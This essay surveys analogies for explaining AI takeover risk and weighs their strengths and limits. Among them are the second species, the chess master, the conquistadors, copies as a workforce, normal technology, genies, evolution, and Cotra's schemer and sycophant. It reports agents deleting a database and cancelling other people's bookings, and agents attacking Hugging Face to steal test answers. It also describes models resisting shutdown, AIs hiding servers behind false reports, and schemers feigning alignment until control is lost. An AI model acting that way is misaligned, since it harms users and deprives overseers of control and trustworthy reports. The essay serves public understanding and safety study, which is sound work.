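Measures against one danger can also interfere with measures against another. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, even if the people in charge of them order it. A company worried about Agent-4 wants systems that never resist the people in charge. The two aims are compatible if the AI refuses only by stopping work. It could decline to help a president cancel an election and still let the president's staff switch it off. But the staff could then replace it with a model that would help, so the protection would last only if somebody other than the president controlled how the replacement was trained.

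## Which comparisons explain why AI could overpower people?

Every takeover story assumes that AI could become powerful enough to defeat people, or at least to keep whatever power they had given it. To explain this quickly to newcomers, writers usually compare AI to something that has already beaten somebody, such as a cleverer species, a chess master, an invading force or a very large workforce. These comparisons illustrate what AI could do, but they don't help explain whether it would want to do it.

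### A second species, and the gorilla problem

Richard Ngo set out the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Ngo argues that people control the world more than any other species does because intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. If AI systems become better than people at the tasks that maintain this control, and don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

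Ngo divides the case that AI could overpower people into four claims, which largely match the four steps behind most takeover stories. He argues only that all of this has a significant chance of happening without a concerted effort to prevent it. The comparison with a species explains only one part of the case, the link between intelligence and control. Ngo supports the claims about goals separately at the end of *AGI safety from first principles*, arguing that training often rewards pursuing goals and that people lack good tools for shaping which goals a system learns.

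When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has only two sentences to explain AI risk, he says that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and concludes, "That's scary." He likes this comparison as an intuition but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

Stuart Russell's version, in *Human Compatible* (2019), is the "gorilla problem". The ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to humans, and gorillas now survive only where people let them. Russell asks whether people could keep their power and independence in a world with much more intelligent machines. People mostly destroyed gorillas' forests for farmland and timber, not because they disliked gorillas. The example therefore shows something the general idea of a second species doesn't, which is that the weaker side can lose nearly everything without the stronger side meaning it any harm.

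Both versions may lead a newcomer to think that AI would be alive, would want to survive and spread as animals do, and would side with its own kind. Evolution gave animals those drives. AI training might produce similar ones, but that needs a separate argument. The comparison also leaves out people's main advantage, which is that developers can test an AI, retrain it and decide whether to create it at all, while gorillas had no such control over early humans.

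History also weakens the comparison, because for most of the time that humans have had brains like today's, they were not much more powerful than other large animals. Their power grew as they accumulated knowledge and tools, and grew fastest after the Industrial Revolution, far too quickly for changes in the brain to explain it. A very intelligent machine on its own might therefore resemble one clever person in the Stone Age more than modern humanity. But an AI would start with much of what people have written down, and Ngo expects AGIs to copy themselves, learn from one another and improve one another. The comparison works better for a population of AI systems that accumulates knowledge than for a single brilliant one.

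### The chess master

An amateur playing chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. Anyone who could predict them all would play just as well. Yudkowsky was using this comparison by 2008, with the former world champion Garry Kasparov as the stronger player. The comparison is a reply to people who think AI couldn't beat them because they can't see how it would. Some writers also use it to justify leaving the details out of a takeover story.

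We can use chess ratings to calculate a weaker player's expected score against a stronger one without knowing what moves either will play. In the Elo system, a player rated *D* points below an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) points per game, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point. If the gap is 800 points, the weaker player should average 1/101 of a point per game, or about one point in a hundred games.

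The formula for predicting chess results from ratings is reliable because people have played millions of rated games. There is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence, so nobody can calculate a rating gap between them. Chess players also start with the same pieces, and both can see the whole board. In a conflict with AI, people would start with nearly all the weapons and the electricity supply, and they could change the rules or stop the game. Newcomers who conclude from chess that the cleverer side always wins may be wrong about other kinds of conflict.

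There is serious dispute about how much of life resembles chess. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a talk, the computer scientist Narayanan distinguishes three limits on human performance. People are bad at chess because they can't calculate enough, and a computer can. In medical research, they lack knowledge that still has to be gathered. In writing, the limit is in the task itself. Narayanan argues that "most tasks aren't like chess". He and his colleague Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests, because chance accounts for most of the remaining error.

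The persuasion prediction matters because an AI with no army would need human helpers. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Kokotajlo and others, replies that some error is unavoidable, but that nothing puts the limit at the level of today's best humans. Somebody writing in 1980 would have taken professional pundits for the limit. Around 1985, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began the research that identified "superforecasters", who beat the previous best, and later methods for combining many people's forecasts did better still. This history shows that earlier assumptions about the limit were wrong, but not how much room for improvement is left, and the paper concedes that forecasting may be one of the areas with the least.

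### The conquistadors

In 2020, Kokotajlo compared AI takeover to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which the winner started with far less than its opponent, unlike in chess, where the sides start equal. Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out to conquer an empire of several million people. He found allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, took the emperor hostage in his own palace, and defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his that had come to arrest him. An uprising then drove him out of the capital with heavy losses. When he returned for the final assault in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

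Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a plague and a civil war. He approached the emperor by promising peace, then captured him and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, but by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says he is responding to a "simplistic model" of military takeover that he kept encountering, in which a conqueror has to be stronger than everyone else combined. He thinks the conquistadors had somewhat better technology, and that experience gave them somewhat better strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. The equivalent for AI would be a war between people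 with AI advisers and people without, that ends with the advisers in charge. This kind of takeover would not require robots until late, if at all.

The conquistadors also fought one another throughout. Kokotajlo infers that AI systems could compete fiercely and still take over, which is relevant to Ngo's doubt about whether many systems would act together. The example is a fair reply to the idea that conquerors who fight each other must fail, but it doesn't address the possibility that some AI systems would side with people.

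Several readers objected that disease mostly explains the conquests. Kokotajlo answered that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the city, that it also killed Cortés's allies, and that plague played no part in Afonso's success. He kept his conclusion after reading more history. Other readers think he understates the advantage of horses and steel against people who had never faced either. If they are right, Mexico and Peru are examples of conquest with a large advantage, and the case that a small one is enough depends mostly on Afonso, who captured ports rather than empires.

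An AI would begin inside somebody's data centre, where the owner could read its messages and cut off its power. The comparison with Cortés is likely to make a newcomer picture AI arriving from outside, because the Aztecs had not built him and he didn't depend on machines they owned. One reader asked why small groups don't conquer countries this way now, and suggested that international law and stronger states would punish them. The same deterrents would apply to an AI's human allies. Kokotajlo warns that a few historical cases prove nothing about AI, but they do show that counting troops and wealth is a poor way to rule out a conquest, and that alliances are the first thing to watch for.

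### A workforce of copies

Holden Karnofsky's comparison, published in Cold Takes in 2022, is based on the number of AIs and doesn't assume they are more skilled than people. He supposes that an AI can do only what a person working remotely from a computer could do, and asks how many such AIs there would be. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever has the machines to train one can run a great many copies.

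1. Training the model takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.
2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years, of work.

The computing power used to train the model could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and might soon number in the billions.

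Karnofsky took his inputs from Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing it would take to create and run AI able to transform the world. He assumed that such AI arrives around 2036 and, for simplicity, that it is one system from one training run. He also assumed that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing in the report's central estimate. He says that using the report's central assumptions throughout would give even more copies, because training would take more computing too. But changing only one input can change the number of copies a great deal.

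| Operations to train | Operations per second to run one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 10²⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 million |
| 10²⁸ | 10¹⁵ | 320,000 |

The machines that trained the AI could run 317 million copies of it at once if training took a year, or about 950 million if it took four months. The number is higher for the shorter training time because the machines must be three times as fast to finish in four months.

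In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei calls the same idea a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects that the resources used to train such a model could run millions of copies of it, given the size that computing clusters should reach by about 2027. Three million copies would be only 1 per cent of Karnofsky's number, but Amodei also expects each to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so they might do the thinking of 30 million to 300 million people. That workforce would match Karnofsky's only at the highest speed, but it would arrive about nine years sooner. Both estimates are for an AI that the writer defined in advance, and Amodei adds that the copies may be slowed by physical processes or slower software.

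"Workforce" and "country" lead to different conclusions. A country has a government, so a newcomer may imagine a single hostile power with a plan. In Amodei's definition, the copies can work independently on unrelated tasks, which is much closer to a labour market. Both words also make 300 million copies sound like 300 million different people. The copies would share the same training and therefore the same blind spots, so asking a thousand of them might be little better than asking one. This could make a takeover harder, because a method that caught one copy lying might catch them all.

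Karnofsky answers the objection that people could switch the servers off. He says the copies would look for a "headquarters" where nobody could do so, either on property that human helpers rented for them or on a company's own servers, hidden by false reports. Even if people kept the number of AIs low as a precaution, one that escaped could rent computers and multiply, a situation Shulman compares to "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Hiding and multiplying would not by themselves overcome the military obstacles, and the argument starts by assuming that AI systems everywhere have decided to act together. Karnofsky acknowledges this assumption, but thinks it worth agreeing first that people would be in trouble if that happened.

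### AI as normal technology

The best-known rival to all these comparisons is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay Narayanan and Kapoor published in April 2025 for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They object to treating AI as "a separate species" and compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and under human direction. They mean "normal" as a description of AI now, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

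Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages in their argument about speed. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations slowly rearrange themselves around them. Each stage has its own delays. Factories had to change their layout and way of working before they benefited much from electricity. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing, whereas the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital system for predicting sepsis had done well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

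The argument about power is more important for takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that species can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and focus instead on power, "the ability to modify one's environment". They argue that people became powerful by making tools and that AI is another tool, so AI should be compared with people who are using AI rather than with an unaided person. They expect a growing share of human work to be controlling AI, through audits, monitoring and limits on what each system can access.

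Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines power differently, as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, such as money. On either definition, a brilliant AI could have no power if it had no money, no legal rights and no machines it could count on. It would have to take these things, or people would have to give them to it. The gorilla and chess master comparisons both leave out this step. The normal-technology framing puts it at the centre, which makes that framing a useful correction for someone who has heard only the other comparisons.

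In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate the idea as a long chain of causes between a more capable model and any effect on society. Many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also admit that the word "normal" misled people, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had made their point. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators, Watters (2026) treats the word as rhetoric. A newcomer could easily take it to mean "nothing to worry about", which is not what Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

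By November 2026 the emphasis had changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They criticise both those who think superintelligence will sweep such obstacles away, including some of the AI industry's fiercest critics as well as its chief executives, and those who treat the obstacles as a reason to change nothing. They ask how trials could become faster, and how society could become more resilient if dangerous models are widely available. On self-improvement, they report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote when asked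 to do open-ended research. They also see a widening gap between tasks without a checkable answer and tasks with one, of which chess is a clear example.

The main reply, from the AI Futures Project, is that the most aggressive users of AI set the pace, and hospitals are among the most cautious. While hospitals were avoiding complicated prediction software, one study found that 76 per cent of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without any institution approving it. Narayanan and Kapoor had countered figures like this by pointing out that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those numbers are now old, and hours may be the wrong measure, since an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting.

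In *AI 2027*, only the AI companies, the government and the armed forces have to adopt AI quickly. The companies face little regulation and know the technology better than anyone. If the dangerous steps happen inside them, it makes little difference that hospitals take twenty years to adopt AI. This is the best of the replies because it holds even though most institutions are slow. It is weaker for later stages, outside the companies, where the AI needs factories, soldiers or voters.

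A joke paper helps answer the claim that superintelligence is meaningless because intelligence has no single definition. The paper "proves" that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because size has no single definition either. A long, thin snake might count as bigger or smaller than a person, but a jumbo jet is bigger on any sensible measure. Likewise, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. The comparison doesn't address the separate claim that intelligence is not power.

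The two sides also disagree about what monitoring can do. The AI Futures Project thinks it will work on systems near human level but not on much more capable ones, and compares the problem to cybersecurity. A good password stops an ordinary thief, but not a national intelligence agency that has decided to get in. Spy agencies therefore also check whether their own staff are loyal, which corresponds to alignment.

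Readers can accept parts of both positions. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) points out that each claim in the superintelligence view combines a direction with a speed and a scale. Someone can think AI will eventually do most AI research but doubt that this will happen within a few years. Despite their differences, Kapoor et al. (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, agree on policies including independent audits, keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own and preventing unmonitored self-improvement.

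Slow change can still be unsafe, however. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on institutions to keep people in control, but in gradual disempowerment those institutions replace people with AI, whether quickly or slowly. The comparison with electricity misses this risk, because electricity could not do a tax inspector's job. Readers who find the normal-technology framing convincing therefore have a good reason to doubt Bostrom's story but a much weaker one to doubt Kulveit's.

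### How a comparison can settle a policy

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, a tool, a weapon, a new electricity and humanity's successor. Maas doesn't try to pick the best. He thinks an analogy can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, and he is more concerned about people who use one without noticing. Officials can get so used to an analogy that they forget it is one, and by then it has influenced which experts they consult, which risks they discuss and which laws they turn to.

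In copyright disputes over image generators, the choice of comparison strongly influences the outcome before anyone argues about the law. Artists who sued the makers of these programs called them "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their pictures. Some defenders instead compared the programs to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. If a judge accepts the collage comparison, the program contains copies and the artists have a strong claim. Under the inspector comparison, training may be fair use, or copyright law may not apply to it.

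The effect has limits. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to favour policing than people who read about it as a "virus", but most people in both groups favoured policing.

Each comparison favours a particular policy. Calling AI a country of geniuses makes it sound like a matter for spies and generals, who may want to keep it secret. Calling it normal technology suggests that existing regulators can each handle it in their own field. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complains that such language misdirects public concern, and gives the example of Donald Trump's speech to the UN in September 2026, which described a race for "super intelligence" that somebody wins. The race comparison implies that the winner keeps the prize, but neither country wins in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*. A government that has already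 accepted the comparison has little reason to consider that result.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes an "analogy trap" in which treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure leads to overlapping and often contradictory rules. It would treat some advanced systems as centres of power, which is itself a comparison, with institutions. The product comparison probably matters most for takeover because it seems so ordinary. Product-safety law deals mainly with what a company sells, and Maas notes that it fails to address risks during development. A regulator who thought of AI as a product would wait for OpenBrain to put Agent-4 on the market, and by then Agent-4 could already have designed its successor.

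## Which comparisons explain why an AI would act against people?

An AI able to overpower people might have no reason to try. To explain why it might try, writers usually compare it to a genie, a child or a disloyal employee, but each comparison covers only part of the reason. Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller account in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), which he revised in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025). He asks what would have to be true of an AI for a takeover attempt to be rational from its own point of view.

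### When would takeover be a rational choice?

Some of Carlsmith's conditions concern agency. The AI must be able to make plans, and those plans must drive what it does. A language model might be able to plan and still write many of its answers without planning. The AI must also stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and know enough about the world to consider taking over.

To have a motive for taking over, an AI must also care, at least partly, about causing some outcome in the world, over a period long enough to seize power and then use it. If an AI has five minutes to fetch a cup of coffee and seizing power would take a month, doing so won't help it fetch the coffee in time.

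Finally, the AI's overall incentives must favour takeover, meaning that its best plan for gaining power looks better to it than its best alternative. Carlsmith compares this to an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and afterwards she would have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, wants the money on those terms, minds lying and stealing, and fears getting caught.

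Suppose she rates her present life at 10 points, life on the run with the money at 30, the lying and stealing at minus 5, and getting caught at minus 40. At even odds the theft is worth minus 7.5 points, so she stays honest. She would steal only if her chance of success were above 77 per cent. A colleague with no scruples who hardly cares about the money might rate success at 11 points, one more than his present life. If he feared getting caught as much as she does, he would steal only if his chance of success were above 98 per cent. If success were certain, he would steal for the one extra point.

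Carlsmith finds that the classic argument for AI risk, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky make it, puts the AI in the position of the colleague who is certain to succeed. They assume that some AI will be able to take over very easily, by many different methods. Such an AI doesn't need to worry about failure, and if it has scruples about one method, it can probably find another that doesn't offend them. A slight preference for having power is then enough to motivate a takeover, and almost any long-term goal would supply one. If takeover is difficult or possible in only a few ways, anyone making the argument has to explain what the AI wants and how badly.

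He expects AI companies to create the right kind of agency by default, because customers want systems that can run a project for a week without help. He is less sure that AIs will have long-term goals. A customer might ask an AI to manage a retirement fund, but few tasks require an AI to care about the distant future. He is least sure about the incentives, even for a superintelligent AI.

One reader of the 2024 essay argued that even an easy takeover might not be in an AI's interest. It could sell its work lawfully and buy a gigantic number of paperclips, while a war would be wasteful and turn other AIs against it. Another reader replied that a takeover need not be violent or unlawful, since AI systems might use lobbying to make disastrous pollution legal. The first reader conceded that the argument doesn't cover a future in which people hand over control voluntarily.

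### Midas, the genie and the paperclips

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food and his daughter turned to gold too. The same sort of thing happens when a genie grants a wish exactly as worded. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, describes the problem mathematically. If a system controls *n* variables and its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values.

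Suppose an AI runs a steelworks and controls how fast the furnaces run and how much of the waste is filtered before it reaches the river. Its score counts only tonnes of steel, and the filter uses electricity that could make more steel, so it will get its best score by filtering nothing. It would pollute the river without any hostility, because keeping the river clean reduces steel output and earns no points. This is outer misalignment, and a more capable system will be more thorough in finding such ways to raise its score.

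In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines someone whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The person has a device that can make any specified outcome happen, and asks it to get his or her mother as far as possible from the centre of the building. The device makes the gas main explode, which throws the mother's body into the air. If the person rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because every correction leaves other ways to satisfy the wording.

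Many people take such stories to mean that the AI will misunderstand its orders. An article by the Future of Life Institute encourages this reading with the example of a household robot that cooks the family cat because it doesn't understand the cat's sentimental value. In an interview with Carlsmith, Patel gave the obvious reply that chatbots understand this sort of thing very well, pointing out that GPT-4 can explain why turning the galaxy into paperclips would be bad.

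Yudkowsky added a note to his essay in May 2024 to correct the misreading. His point was how much information people would have to put into an AI's goals. The device in the story isn't an AI, and he was not arguing that AI would fail to understand human values. A genie could know exactly what Midas meant and still turn his daughter to gold, so a system's ability to explain human values doesn't show that it will act on them.

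The paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns everything into paperclips, causes a similar confusion. Most people hear it as a story about a factory owner who gave a careless order. According to the reference entry *paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky has said he meant inner misalignment. In his version, people gave the AI some other goal, but it ended up with one that looks completely arbitrary to them. A newcomer who knows only the popular version will probably suggest a more careful order, which would not prevent inner misalignment.

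Another version of Bostrom's story is meant to show that even a carefully limited order can lead to takeover. An AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists and make spares. Carlsmith finds the silliness of this example instructive, because the AI's plan makes sense only if takeover has almost no downside for it. An AI that is already 99.9 per cent sure of its paperclip can gain at most a tenth of a percentage point of certainty. If attempting a takeover carried even a 1 per cent risk that people would destroy the paperclip, the AI would do better not to try.

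Schneier and Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), apply the old stories to present-day agents. In April an agent doing a routine task deleted a company's database and all its backups. In another case, reported in August, an agent got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's bookings. Schneier and Raghavan propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions depart from what the person meant.

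Unlike Yudkowsky, they think failure to understand is still part of the problem, because AI can't yet grasp all the context that people leave unsaid. In the gym case, the agent may not have realised that its user would object, or it may have realised and given this no weight. Someone could test this by asking the agent beforehand whether the user would approve. If it said no and cancelled the bookings anyway, better understanding would not have helped.

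The genie comparison fits Schneier and Raghavan's third example, the attack on Hugging Face, less well. Most of the agents were trying to find out how the scorer worked, more like a student studying the examiner, though Schneier and Raghavan say the aim was to steal the answers to a test.

### "Grown" like a plant, or like a species

Midas chose his own wish, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers can't even choose an AI's goals, because modern AI is "grown" through training and not built. *Deadly by Default*, a primer for newcomers by a writer who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that many different systems could pass developers' tests for a trait such as honesty, and most of them would not be what the developers had in mind.

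Human evolution is the usual example. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more surviving children, and it produced people who want sex, friendship and success. Those desires led to children fairly reliably until people invented contraception, and now many people satisfy them without having children. People can learn what natural selection favoured, but knowing it doesn't make them want larger families.

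This comparison illustrates inner misalignment, and it's a better answer than the genie story to anyone who thinks an AI clever enough to understand people would do what they want. It also shows how a fault can stay hidden. For most of human history, nobody could have told by counting children whether people wanted sex or descendants, because sex usually led to children. But the comparison doesn't explain why an AI would turn against anyone. People who use contraception don't have to deceive or overpower evolution, because it has no plans and can't object.

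In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith doubts how well the comparison with evolution fits AI. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as arguing that training will give AI a tangle of strange drives, that the world such an AI would most like is worthless to people, and that a superintelligence could bring that world about. Natural selection could not have made early humans care directly about their genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. AI models, however, learn what people mean by "honest" and "helpful" from human writing early in their development, so later training can build on those concepts. Carlsmith accepts that a model could still understand these concepts without caring about them.

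Carlsmith also thinks people can be safe even if an AI doesn't want exactly the future they want, as long as it follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power. The AI would be rejecting the act itself, so its refusal could hold even if its other motives were odd. Similarly, image-recognition programs can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no person would make. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an obedient AI is a better aim for now than a perfectly benevolent one, but they expect that attempt to fail too. Carlsmith is more hopeful, though he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such refusals from AI that is smarter than people and has alien motives.

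The word "grown" is useful for someone who imagines programmers writing an AI's goals line by line. But it can also suggest that developers just wait to see what they get, although they choose the training data, decide what to reward, and can stop training whenever they like.

### A child who has to hire an adult

Cotra used a more personal comparison in a 2021 guest post on Karnofsky's blog. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire someone to run the company, invest the money and make the decisions a parent would make. With no CVs or references, the child has to judge candidates by whatever interviews and trials an eight-year-old can think of. There are three kinds of candidates.

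| Candidate | What they want | Why the child might hire them | Misalignment in the equivalent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint | What is good for the child in the long run | They do the job well | None |
| Sycophant | The child's approval now | Their plans sound good to an eight-year-old | Outer |
| Schemer | The company's money and power, for purposes of their own | They behave like a saint until they have control | Inner |

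The child could ask the candidates to explain their plans, but has no way to tell which plan is best. If the child chose the candidate whose decisions matched their own, the company would be run the way an eight-year-old would run it. A long trial would expose incompetent candidates, but a schemer would behave well until it ended.

A sycophantic AI can do a lot of damage without any plan of its own. If people reward a biotechnology model for producing cures quickly, it might secretly release diseases it already knows how to treat.

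Cotra gives a more detailed example of a scheming AI, a model that people train to design medicines. Early in training, learning more physics and chemistry nearly always leads to better medicines, so the model comes to value scientific understanding for its own sake. Later it learns enough about the world to realise that it is an AI in training and that its developers wanted it to care about medicine. They would retrain it if it showed its real interest, so it designs medicines as they hoped until they can no longer control it. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn, but Cotra also explains where the hidden goal came from.

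Her evidence that training can settle on an unexpected rule is much more modest. If every example of some made-up object is red and has the same shape, most people will identify the next one by its shape, while neural networks usually go by colour. Both rules fit all the examples, so the training gives the network no reason to switch. This shows that a network can learn something other than what its developers intended, but learning to identify objects by colour is very different from forming a secret plan.

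The child's search covers more of Carlsmith's conditions than any of the other comparisons. The schemer makes plans, has long-term aims, and can expect a huge reward at little risk because the child is too young to stop the theft. But the story takes the agency and the aims for granted, because its candidates are adult humans. Job candidates already have aims when they apply, whereas a model acquires whatever aims it has during training, while developers can still influence them. The child also has nobody to help with the interviews, but AI companies can train some models to report on others. Cotra notes, however, that pessimists expect schemers to cooperate with one another once they are collectively stronger than people.

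### Employees and corporations

Carlsmith's thief is a more balanced comparison than the schemer, because most employees who could steal from their company don't. The newcomer can see reasons to stay honest as well as reasons to steal. The comparison also suggests two kinds of remedy, which Carlsmith calls "motivation control" and "option control". Parents teach children that stealing is wrong, which is motivation control, and shops lock their doors, which is option control. Neither works perfectly, but together they prevent a lot of crime. An AI company could likewise try to give a model values that rule out theft, while monitoring it closely enough that a theft would probably fail.

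A dishonest employee can illustrate either kind of misalignment. A salesman who invents orders to earn a bonus is doing what the bonus scheme rewards, which is the outer kind. One who works hard for years to get access to the company's accounts and then sends the money to a political cause is closer to the inner kind. But newcomers already know why a person would want money. An AI doesn't need money to live on, so anyone using the comparison still has to explain what the AI would want power for. The comparison also becomes misleading if the AI is too capable for locks or police to stop.

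The comparison with a corporation doesn't depend on any individual being greedy. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls an article by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who said that what really pursues a single goal regardless of the consequences is a big corporation, which exists to increase its value to shareholders. Chiang and Mitchell use this to argue against the takeover stories, because they think people have taken their idea of AI from capitalism.

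But the comparison can also help explain those stories. A company can poison a river because clean-up costs money, even if none of its staff wants a poisoned river. This is an example of outer misalignment, and newcomers can understand it without believing that the company is conscious. Companies also plan years ahead and weigh the risk of fines, so they meet most of Carlsmith's conditions. However, the comparison leaves out the fact that companies consist of people, who can resign, go to the press or refuse an order. It may also persuade newcomers that profit is the whole problem, although a charity or a government laboratory could just as easily train an AI on a bad measure.

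### Do the comparisons read human motives into machines?

The Quanta essay, published in April 2026, makes the general objection to this way of talking. It checks the records of two well-known tests that public speakers had presented as evidence that AI manipulates people and wants to survive. In both tests, the researchers had given the model its goal and much of the means to achieve it, which the speakers left out. The essay concludes that today's systems show no sign of having desires of their own, and that such stories are good advertising for AI companies.

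This is fair criticism of how people retell the tests. If researchers tell a model that one goal matters above everything else, the result can't show that the model would have chosen that goal itself. But most takeover stories don't claim that an AI starts with a will to live. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner whose account of one test the essay disputes, replied that survival is only a subgoal of whatever task people set, an argument known as instrumental convergence.

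Mitchell doesn't think intelligence works like that. A person you ask for a cup of coffee doesn't start collecting the world's resources to make sure nothing gets in the way. Carlsmith uses the same example and partly agrees, since anyone who considered taking over the world for a coffee would reject the idea at once. But he thinks they would reject it because it's a terrible way to get coffee. That reason would be weaker for an AI with a bigger task and an easier route to power.

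Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist also quoted in the essay, has a deeper objection. He thinks a system can care about surviving only if it has to keep itself going, as a living cell does. He imagines a robot that overheats when it works and loses its skills when it doesn't. If asked to do something, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. Such a system would put survival before any task, so survival could never be just a subgoal, and the robot would make a poor servant. He may be right about caring, but a chess program protects its king without caring about anything, and people dealing with an AI that resists shutdown will mostly be concerned with what it does.

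Mitchell herself says that AI systems with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing". *Deadly by Default* similarly says that its argument doesn't require AI to be conscious or hostile.

The Hugging Face attack came after the Quanta essay, and it is harder to dismiss as something the researchers had scripted. But the agents were still pursuing a task people had set, so the attack is better evidence for Hinton's subgoals than for a will to survive.

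The objection also matters because newcomers already tend to think of AI as a person. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked nearly 13,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like...". By their measures, the answers became 34 per cent more human-like and 41 per cent warmer over that period. Someone who pictures AI as a friendly assistant can easily start picturing a treacherous one after hearing about schemers. The steelworks or the corporation may be a better comparison to start with, because neither requires the listener to imagine a villain.

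### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

The contraception and schemer comparisons both suggest that an AI could behave well throughout its training and badly afterwards. Carlsmith thinks the evidence up to late 2025 was more encouraging, because fairly simple training had produced models that behaved well in many situations unlike the ones they were trained on. He complains that worried researchers count Sydney, the hostile Bing chatbot, as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the rarity of such cases as evidence that it's easy. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* also describes current models positively, but expresses strong worry about future ones.

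Carlsmith also looked at why models misbehaved. Those that deceived people or resisted shutdown were mostly trying to finish a task, be helpful or prevent harm, though some may have come to value survival or power for its own sake. He had not seen a worrying case of a model going rogue for a strange long-term goal, like the drug designer's private interest in physics, but he warned that this could change quickly. He wrote this shortly before starting a job at Anthropic.

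The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this pattern, since they were trying to pass a test. Their behavior is less reassuring about whether AIs will refuse. Some agents left, so their inhibitions carried over to a situation that OpenAI had not planned. But one agent stopped and then resumed when another prompted it, so its inhibition was only weak, in Carlsmith's terms.

How much this matters depends on what people need the next AI systems to do. Carlsmith hopes that if systems able to transform research follow instructions about as reliably as the models of 2025, people can safely use them for much of the work on alignment. A reader of his 2024 essay expects such systems to favour plans that look harmless but shift conditions a little further in the systems' favour. If that reader is right, people using these systems for alignment work would be like the child in Cotra's story asking a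 schemer to help interview the other candidates.

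## Does a newcomer need a detailed story or a general argument?

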